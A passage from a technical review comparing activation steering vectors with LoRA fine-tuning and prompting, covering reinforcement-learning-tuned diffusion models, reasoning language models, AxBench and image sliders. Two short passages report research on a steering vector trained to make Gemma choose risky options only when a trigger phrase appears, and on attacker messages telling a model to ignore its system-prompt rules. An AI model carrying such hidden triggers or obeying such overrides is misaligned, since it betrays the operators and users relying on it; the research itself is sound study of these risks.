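For the tests, they trained LoRAs for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They applied every combination of the styles to three models and used classifiers to check the answers. Vectors from the plain LoRAs produced a requested style 42.6% of the time, and a correction that reduces curvature raised this to 46.4%. Activation Transport reached 30.3% and the difference of means 27.4%. Most of the lead over Activation Transport came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (64.7% against 25.4%). On Gemma 4 E2B, the two methods scored almost the same, 32.0%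 and 31.3%.

Adding the original LoRAs together produced the requested styles 78.2% of the time. Because the LoRAs acted on every layer and the vectors acted on only one, the comparison overstates the loss from converting LoRAs to vectors.

### Vectors fitted to image models tuned by reinforcement learning

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) trained the fixed vectors rather than computing them as averages, and recovered most of the effect of fine-tuning.

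They studied models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates pictures, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Some rewards estimate which picture people would prefer. Others check whether a program can read the requested words in the picture (OCR), or whether the right objects appear with the right colours and positions (GenEval). Such improvements seem to need changes that depend on the prompt, since every prompt asks for different words or objects.

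Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a diffusion transformer with separate residual streams for text and image tokens. Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added vectors after its blocks. Every token in a stream receives the same vector, whatever the prompt or starting noise. There are separate vectors for the two streams, for the runs with and without the prompt, and for early and late timesteps. The model has 47 block outputs of 1,536 numbers each, counting both streams, so the vectors contain

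47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768 numbers

compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that reinforcement learning had produced.

#### The fitting loss

The vectors s learn to imitate the tuned model's predicted velocity v:

1. Generate pictures with the tuned model from training prompts.
2. Add noise to a picture to get xₜ.
3. Run the tuned model and the original model with the vectors on xₜ, using the same prompt y.
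4. Adjust only the vectors to reduce

 ‖v(xₜ, t, y; original + s) − v(xₜ, t, y; tuned)‖²

Half-finished images without a prompt go through the same steps. The training target comes from a second model, unlike a concept slider's target. The loss does not include the reward. Meral and colleagues used the reward on validation prompts to decide how long to train, but deciding by the loss alone made no detectable difference.

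For comparison, they computed a difference of means by averaging each model's block outputs over tokens, prompts and timesteps, then subtracting the original model's averages from the tuned model's. The table shows how much of the tuned model's gain in reward each kind of vector recovered.

| Model | Reward | Averages | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore (human preference) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
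| SD3.5-M, no penalty for drifting from the original | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | HPSv2.1 (human preference) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 1.3B, video | HPSv3 (human preference) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 5B, video, all weights tuned | rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

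On the six image models, fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain from fine-tuning, while averages recovered 12% to 79%. The original SD3.5-M rendered the requested words exactly right in 21.4% of its pictures, compared with 62.9% for the OCR-tuned model and 60.2% for the original with fitted vectors.

Averages fail for different reasons with different rewards. For PickScore, they point in nearly the right direction but are too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For OCR, they point in the wrong direction, since using only the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averages kept 96% of the gain. An average describes the typical change in activations, which may differ from the change that makes text legible.

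Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Random vectors of the same length lowered PickScore by 4.7 points. Adjusting all the pictures to the tuned model's colours recovered only 8% of that model's gain. When Meral and colleagues replaced the trained weight changes with random ones and fitted vectors to those, the vectors matched the velocities only about half as well, so a fixed vector can't reproduce the effect of just any weight change this closely.

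The vectors also reproduced the tuned model's faults. The PickScore model's pictures had 55% of the original model's colour variation and about half its variety for a given prompt, and the vectors lowered both by almost the same amount.

#### Training vectors directly on the reward

Fitting the vectors requires a tuned model to imitate. Meral and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train only the vectors, starting from zero. These vectors reached 103.6% of the tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on OCR. Vectors of this form can therefore achieve the full gain, so the fitted vectors fell short because of the fitting. In a study with 25 raters, pictures made with the vectors won 62–65% of comparisons with the original model's pictures and 52% of comparisons with the tuned models'.

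### How one constant has different effects on different prompts

The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so anything specific to the prompt must come from the frozen model. Most of the gain comes from the text stream, the run with the prompt and the early timesteps. Vectors limited to all three contain only 35,328 numbers but recovered 89.5% of the gain on OCR and 73.7% on PickScore.

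A shift in the text stream can affect the image only through attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The model compares an image token's query with every token's key to compute a weight for each token, then takes the weighted sum of the values. In SD3.5-M, image tokens attend to text tokens and to one another.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the text keys and values that image tokens attend to with those from the unsteered model. The vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain on OCR and 10.5% on PickScore. The tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of their gains under the same intervention, so they depend on the route too. When the OCR-tuned model instead received text keys and values from the original model with OCR vectors, it kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 44.0% when the vectors were for PickScore. This is the best evidence that the vectors do something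 similar to what reinforcement learning did, and don't just achieve a similar score.

A formula for one part of an attention layer shows how a constant can act selectively. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to text and the rest to the picture, and every text key moves by the same vector δ. With q as the token's query and d as its length in coordinates, the new share m′ satisfies

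m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q·δ / √d)

The same δ can make one part of the picture attend much more to the text and leave another part unchanged. For example, two image tokens might each give 20% of their attention to text, so m/(1 − m) is 0.25. If q·δ/√d is 1.39 for the first token, the exponential is about 4, which raises the ratio to 1 and the text share to 50%. If q·δ/√d is 0 for the second token, its share stays at 20%.

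The extra attention brings in information from the current prompt, such as "Deep Learning" on a neon sign or "Tacos Save Lives" on a food truck. In the real model, normalisation before attention makes the shift vary somewhat between text tokens, so the formula only illustrates the mechanism.

Adding a constant to the keys doesn't work in cross-attention, where image tokens attend only to text. Shifting every key equally changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the attention weights stay the same. In Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention, adding a constant only to the input used to compute the keys recovered none of the HPSv3 gain. Adding a constant to the whole text input, which also changes the values, recovered about all of it.

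Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma. They trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They always added the vector to the last token, yet the model's choices depended almost perfectly on the trigger. When they restored the last token's original attention queries, the trigger stopped working. The vector had probably made that token attend to the trigger when it was present.

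### New subjects need more than a constant

Fixed vectors do less well when fine-tuning teaches a model something it couldn't draw before. DreamBooth uses ordinary supervised training to teach an image model a particular person or object from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained a DreamBooth LoRA for each on FLUX.1-dev, and fitted vectors to the results. They also fitted a second LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors.

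The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, and the small LoRA recovered more for each of the six people, from 81% to 91%. For four subjects from public DreamBooth LoRAs, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% and the small LoRA 94% to 100%. The vectors reproduced a subject's general appearance but missed details, such as the painted face of a toy cat.

The small LoRA had no such advantage on the models tuned by reinforcement learning. On SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev and Wan2.2, there was no detectable difference between the LoRA and the vectors. On Wan2.1, the LoRA recovered 69.7% of the gain, while the vectors recovered 111.9%. A change that depends on the input therefore helps with new faces but, at this size, not with these rewards.

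### Training only vectors for reasoning in language models

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) had already trained steering vectors in language models by reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, they added one trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer, froze all other weights and rewarded correct answers to maths problems. The table gives the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on problems from the same set.

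| Model | Before training | All weights | Vectors only | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |

The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gain from training all the weights. On MATH, a harder set, they recovered 80% to 116%. LoRAs closed much of the remaining gap on GSM8K but had more parameters.

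Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. They acknowledge that this assumes a vector can only strengthen existing features. Some of the gain may also come from how the models format their answers. The reward required the answer to be inside a special marker, and a model that scores 0.6% before training probably often fails to follow that format.

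In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, mainly by making the answer more likely to begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the vector favoured the word "Step".

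The vector at the second-to-last layer did more. In the Qwen model it worked mostly through the final MLP and left the attention patterns unchanged, whereas the vectors in SD3.5-M depend on attention. Some vectors transferred between related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5 1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors, but vectors from the maths version of the 7B model made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

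#### Rewards without correct answers

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained similar vectors without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and attempts that match the most common answer earn a reward. Training 100,352 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 45.9% to 76.7%, almost the same as training all 7.6 billion parameters (77.0%). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 79.5%, compared with 83.8% for full training.

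The models had trained on these same problems, though without the answers. On 4,500 other MATH problems, the vectors raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9% and from 52.5% to 75.4%, so most of the improvement carried over.

A LoRA of the same size did worse on Qwen2.5-7B (69.3%) and about as well on the maths model (78.8%). On LogicVista, a test of reasoning about pictures, the LoRA lowered a vision-language model's accuracy from 37.5% to 35.9%, while the vectors raised it to 43.4%. With so few parameters, a change that depends on the input can work less well than fixed vectors.

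#### New behaviour or new knowledge

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They added vectors for different kinds of reasoning step and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply each. This recovered roughly 76% of the performance gain for models trained by reinforcement learning, and far less for models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers. Because the vectors switch on and off, the method is more flexible than adding a constant vector.

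Whether vectors can replace fine-tuning probably depends more on what the original model already contains than on whether the training is reinforcement learning or supervised. Wang and colleagues used supervised training, and their vectors matched LoRAs. One of their tasks taught Gemma that a code name such as "City 12345" stood for a real city. Gemma already knew the city and only had to connect the name to it. In the DreamBooth experiment, where vectors did not replace supervised training, FLUX.1-dev had never seen the six invented people it had to learn.

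### What this implies for concept sliders

A slider trained on prompts should be a good candidate to replace with vectors, because it only strengthens a contrast that the frozen model can already produce. One could fit vectors to a finished slider with Meral and colleagues' loss, or train them directly on the slider's own target without making a LoRA first. Averaging the slider's changes to activations would be quicker, but the OCR and GenEval results suggest that the averages could miss most of the effect.

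Sliders trained on pairs of images may be harder to replace. An unusual eyebrow shape, for example, could be new to the model, as the toy cat's face was. In language models, LoRRA is another plausible candidate for replacement with fixed vectors, because its target also comes from the frozen model.

The practical advantage of fixed vectors would be their size. A set of vectors for SD3.5-M is 65 times smaller than the LoRA it imitates. Ostermann and colleagues rate both LoRAs and steering as easy to undo, so reversibility is not a reason to switch.

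None of these experiments fitted vectors to a concept slider, and vectors that earn high rewards might not meet a slider's other requirements. A slider must work over a range of strengths, but Meral and colleagues fitted their vectors at strength 1 and report their main results there. It must also leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which the rewards don't measure. Vectors would also need to work when many sliders are combined, and in Kunda and colleagues' experiments, adding vectors for several styles worked much less well than adding LoRAs.

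The architecture may also matter. The original sliders were for Stable Diffusion XL, a U-Net with cross-attention, where adding the same vector to every text key has no effect. Vectors could still act through the values and other layers, as they did in Wan2.1, but Meral and colleagues tested only diffusion transformers.

The conclusions about reinforcement learning rest on eight tuned models, all trained with policy-gradient methods, which need only a score for each output. The experiments did not test methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected pictures, or methods that pass the reward's gradient back through the image model. The video results cover two models, chosen because they were the only two of six whose own training had clearly raised the reward. Vectors reproduce most of the gain, but this doesn't prove that the tuned models need a constant shift to achieve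 it.

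## Comparing steering with prompting

A user can ask a chatbot to be brief, or an image model for a stormy sky, without computing a vector or training a LoRA. Steering is worth the extra work only where it does something a good prompt can't. Most of the studies so far compared steering methods mainly with each other, so they leave open where steering does better than prompting.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two per model. The concepts come from automatically labelled sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the methods can learn from 72 example answers that contain it and 72 that don't.

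The model has to answer an ordinary request well while working the concept into the answer:

1. Take ten requests from AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions for chatbots, and generate answers at several steering strengths.
2. Have a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f).
3. Combine the ratings into their harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f).
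4. Choose the best strength for each concept on five of the requests and report the score on the other five.

The harmonic mean is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A fluent answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, as does a string of on-topic words that makes no sense.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
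|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting performed best on average, well ahead of every method that adds a single vector. The difference of means did well in a separate test of detecting concepts in text, which again shows that a method can detect concepts well without steering well. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test.

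The prompts in this comparison were better than most users would write, since a larger language model wrote them and some included worked examples. The choice of concepts may also have helped prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes concepts taken from sparse autoencoders for often being very narrow and for not being organized by subject or level of detail. A narrow topic is easier to specify in a prompt than honesty or a personality trait.

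The low score for sparse autoencoders depends partly on their labels, which may be wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses steering to check the labels and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### Reference-free Preference Steering

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on AxBench, tried to close the gap between steering and prompting with a better way of training vectors. Their NeurIPS paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduces Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which learns from pairs of answers to the same request x: an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that contains the concept.

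An earlier method, BiPO, also used such pairs but rewarded the steered model for staying close to the original. This works against steering, because the original model finds many steered answers very improbable, such as one about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS drops that restriction. With the vector added at a random strength, training increases

Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ|x) − (1/|y|) · log p(y|x)

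where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight β is the gap between the original model's log-probabilities for y and yᶜ, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. If the original model gives y a log-probability of −40 and yᶜ one of −55, β is 15, so improbable answers count for more.

Training also increases a second quantity, Δ⁻, in which the ordinary answer is the preferred one. For this, the program projects the vector out of every activation that has a positive dot product with it. One vector thus learns both to add the concept and to remove it. With σ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

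−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

The table compares prompting to steering with a single vector, trained either by RePS or by the usual method of making the example answers more probable. The last two columns show results for Gemma 3 on a smaller set of 100 concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
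| Vector, usual training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

The RePS vector scored higher than prompting in one of the six settings and reached about 82% of prompting's score in four others. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on Gemma 2. On the two largest models, RePS improved little on the usual training, and prompting still scored clearly higher.

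#### When the user disputes the instructions

A prompt is part of the text, so later text can contradict it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules of the kind a company might put in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, and an attacker's message that told the model to ignore them. For Gemma 3 27B, a prompt forbidding the behaviour scored 0.275 out of 2, while subtracting a RePS vector scored 0.734. For the 12B model, the scores were 0.427 and 0.870. Larger models resisted less with only the prompt, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

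Another attack fills the conversation with examples that break the rule. On the 12B model, the vector resisted this attack much better than a system prompt in the usual position before the user's message. A prompt placed after the message did about as well as the vector, but the model tended to reveal the prompt's contents to the user.

Wu and colleagues found that, without an attack, prompting was also better than steering at suppressing a concept (1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model), even though the requests called for that concept. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that prompting was better than steering at adding concepts but worse at removing them. Evidence on removal is therefore mixed, except where someone is trying to override the prompt.

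### Vectors that beat the prompt

A prompt also changes activations, so one can measure and copy its effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write answers under a steering prompt, then ran it on those answers with and without the prompt. The difference in activations was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. A fixed vector therefore makes large changes at tokens that a prompt would barely affect.

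Their replacement lets each activation h set its own strength:

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and training fits w, b and z at every layer so that the activations match those the prompt produces. If w·h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, steering adds 3αz at the first token and nothing at the second.

On AxBench at layer 20, this method scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Fixed vectors with the same training target scored 0.783 and 1.053, so much of the improvement over earlier vectors came from imitating the prompt at every layer. The method beat prompting because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. The example answers came from a much stronger language model, which may explain why the method outperformed prompting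 Gemma directly.

Steering and prompting also work together. On a set of formatting instructions, Gemma 2 9B complied 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone and 93.1% when Heyman and Vandeputte added steering at one layer, with almost no loss of coherence. On some other models, the combination made the text less coherent.

#### Truthfulness, emotion and long conversations

AxBench's ranking doesn't hold for every kind of concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a difference-of-means vector and filters out the directions in which other concepts vary more than the target does. When about 90% of the training examples came from one topic, the vector lost 46% of its AxBench score without this filtering and 12% with it.

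On AxBench itself, prompting still scored higher, at 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B. But the filtered vectors beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. Gemma scored 92.2 on TruthfulQA with the vectors, 79.5 without steering and 71.9 with a prompt. The comparison was uneven, however, because the prompt was one short instruction, while the researchers tuned the vector's settings for each concept. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

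Vectors can also have an advantage in long conversations, where the system prompt gets further from the current turn. Over 20 turns with Qwen3 8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, however, the share fell from 36% to 10% because the model began to repeat itself.

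### Adding a vector to the encoded prompt

In image models, prompts have a clearer weakness: the coarse control that led to concept sliders. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, keep the prompt as the means of control but make it adjustable. They add a steering vector to the encoded prompt and leave the image network alone:

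1. A language model writes 100 contrast pairs, such as "a shot of a young person" and "a shot of an old person", with other attributes balanced.
2. The text encoder turns them into vectors. The method averages only the vectors of the words that differ, takes the difference of means and scales it to length 1.
3. A language model chooses which words in the user's prompt to steer. To add a smile to "a man in a park", it picks "man".
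4. The method adds the vector, multiplied by the strength, to the chosen words.

The third step strongly affects the edits. On FLUX.1-dev, steering only the first token hardly changed the picture. Steering every token gave the strongest edits but moved the pictures much further from the originals. The distance on DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, was 0.34 instead of 0.20.

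#### Finding the range of strengths

The useful range of strengths depends on the concept and the prompt. Ekin and Gandelsman first estimate a maximum strength from how far the example prompts extend along the direction, and double it if the picture still looks reasonable. They then generate pictures at evenly spaced strengths. Their algorithm moves each strength towards the neighbour whose picture differs more from its own, and adds a new strength wherever a gap is too wide. Finally, it discards strengths that change the picture too little or too much. The search takes about 14 images and 26 seconds per prompt.

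The result did about as well as a trained slider. On FLUX.1-dev, the edits had a gain of 0.38, as measured by a model that answers questions about images, compared with 0.36 for a concept slider trained for FLUX.1-dev. With the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit, the gain rose to 0.63. SliderEdit, which trains LoRAs, reached 0.75, but it used a different editor, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the method from the quality of the image model.

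Ekin and Gandelsman also score smoothness. For each step along the slider, they calculate its share p of the total change in the concept and its share q of the total visible change, then compute

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Lower is better, and the text vector scored 0.39 against 0.41 for the trained slider. A low score doesn't guarantee a smooth slider, though. If the whole change happens in one jump, p and q are both 1 for that step and 0 for the others, which gives a perfect score of 0. The score needs to be read alongside a measure of whether the steps are equal, such as the one Ezra and colleagues used.

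Like a slider trained on prompts, a text vector can't produce a picture that the model is unable to draw. FLUX.1, for example, drew five fingers whether the prompt specified five or six. Adding a vector to a prompt lets the user control how strongly an attribute appears.

### Comparing methods at equal amounts of change

A setting of 2 can have a stronger effect on one slider than on another, even if both run from 0 to 4, because the number multiplies a different vector or LoRA in each and the method's designers choose its units. Turning any slider up also tends to produce both more of the concept and more unwanted change. A comparison at default settings can therefore favour whichever method has the stronger default.

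Suppose method A adds a smile to 60% of pictures at a DreamSim distance of 0.5, and method B to 50% at a distance of 0.3. A's higher success rate doesn't show that it is better, because A also changes the pictures more. If B reaches 80% when its strength is raised until its distance is also 0.5, B is better at that level of change.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) compared concept sliders with their own method in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), on about 2.5 million questions and answers so that it could answer questions about an image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After 6 of 28 denoising steps, DAO correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details that the prompt had left open. A vision-language model given the image decoded at that step answered 43.5%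 of them correctly.

The same network can steer. For a pencil sketch, one of the questions is what medium the image is in, with "Pencil" as the desired answer a⁺ and "Photography" as the undesired one a⁻. A LoRA on the image model learns to reduce

log(1 + exp(ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)))

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that DAO gives an answer. A second term keeps DAO's answers to general questions, such as where the subject is, close to what they were. Each LoRA takes about 18 minutes to train, but training DAO first takes about nine days on one graphics card.

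Yamamoto and colleagues tested eight attributes, including four art styles, rain and golden-hour light. They tried several strengths for each method and kept those that held the average DreamSim distance from the unsteered pictures below a limit. The table shows the highest success rate, as scored by a judge model, within each limit. The first row gives results with the vision-language model in place of DAO.

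| Method | Distance up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| DAO | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

DAO scored highest at every limit, but its lead over the sliders shrank from 24 points to 5 as the limit rose. It beat them on seven of the eight attributes at the strictest limit. At the loosest, it beat them on four, tied on two and lost on watercolour and sepia.

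Several choices probably hurt the sliders. They had four strengths to choose from, while DAO had six. With such coarse steps, a slider that slightly exceeded the limit had to drop to a much weaker setting. The watercolour slider's success rate jumped from 19% to 100% when the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.4, which suggests that a setting in between would have done better. The sliders were also active from the first denoising step, although Gandikota and colleagues switch them on later. The slider formula also had no preservation prompts, while DAO's loss had a preservation term.

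Yamamoto and colleagues chose the strengths and measured success on the same 32 prompts per attribute, which favours a method with more settings to try. AxBench avoids this by splitting its requests between the two steps. The test also left out the obvious alternative of adding "as a pencil sketch" to the prompt, so nobody knows how well that would have done at the same DreamSim distance.

Matching the amount of change removes the advantage of pushing harder, but it doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted change. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch requires altering most of the picture, so a strict limit can penalize a successful edit. An age slider could change someone's gender as well as their age and stay within the limit.

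### What the judges miss

If a judge scores only the presence of the concept, incoherent text can score well. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steered a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with differences of means. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered the combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the text was incoherent, but the concept score was still rising.

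This failure lowers AxBench's harmonic mean, but some others don't. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction-following. An answer could become less accurate or less safe without scoring lower.

Image judges have a similar weakness. For "minimal composition", the LoRA trained with the vision-language model replaced the whole scene with a close-up of a glowing display. It still succeeded in 41% of pictures at the strictest limit, compared with 31% for DAO, because the judge checked only whether the image was minimal with a plain background. A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure the degree of change, and controlling that degree is the main reason to use a slider.

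People have checked the text judges more than the image judges. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 answers. They ranked five methods in the same order as the judge model, although the judge was stricter about fluency. Yamamoto and colleagues had a second model check DAO's answers about images, and the two judges agreed more than 90% of the time. They did not compare either judge with human ratings, and the check did not cover the steered images.

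#### Two kinds of success

A text answer is usually judged on whether it is good and contains the concept, even if it is completely different from the unsteered model's answer. An edited image is usually compared with the original, and only one thing should have changed. These standards differ because of how the models generate. An image model can start twice from the same noise and produce two pictures that match almost everywhere. In a language model, one changed word affects every word after it, and two good answers may have few words in common.

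The same edit could therefore pass one test and fail the other. A steered image that is attractive, matches its prompt and shows an old man would score well under AxBench's rules even if he were not the man in the original image. The age slider is meant to change the man's age without changing who he is.

Text researchers sometimes hold side effects equal when comparing methods. Heyman and Vandeputte compared personality steering with prompting at the same level of coherence, and their best method beat prompting on all three models, by 83.9 to 71.6 on Qwen2.5 7B and by about one point on the two Llama models. But coherence depends only on the new text. A test closer to the slider's would check whether the steered answer still makes the same points as the original, and whether traits that nobody meant to steer, such as tone, have stayed the same.
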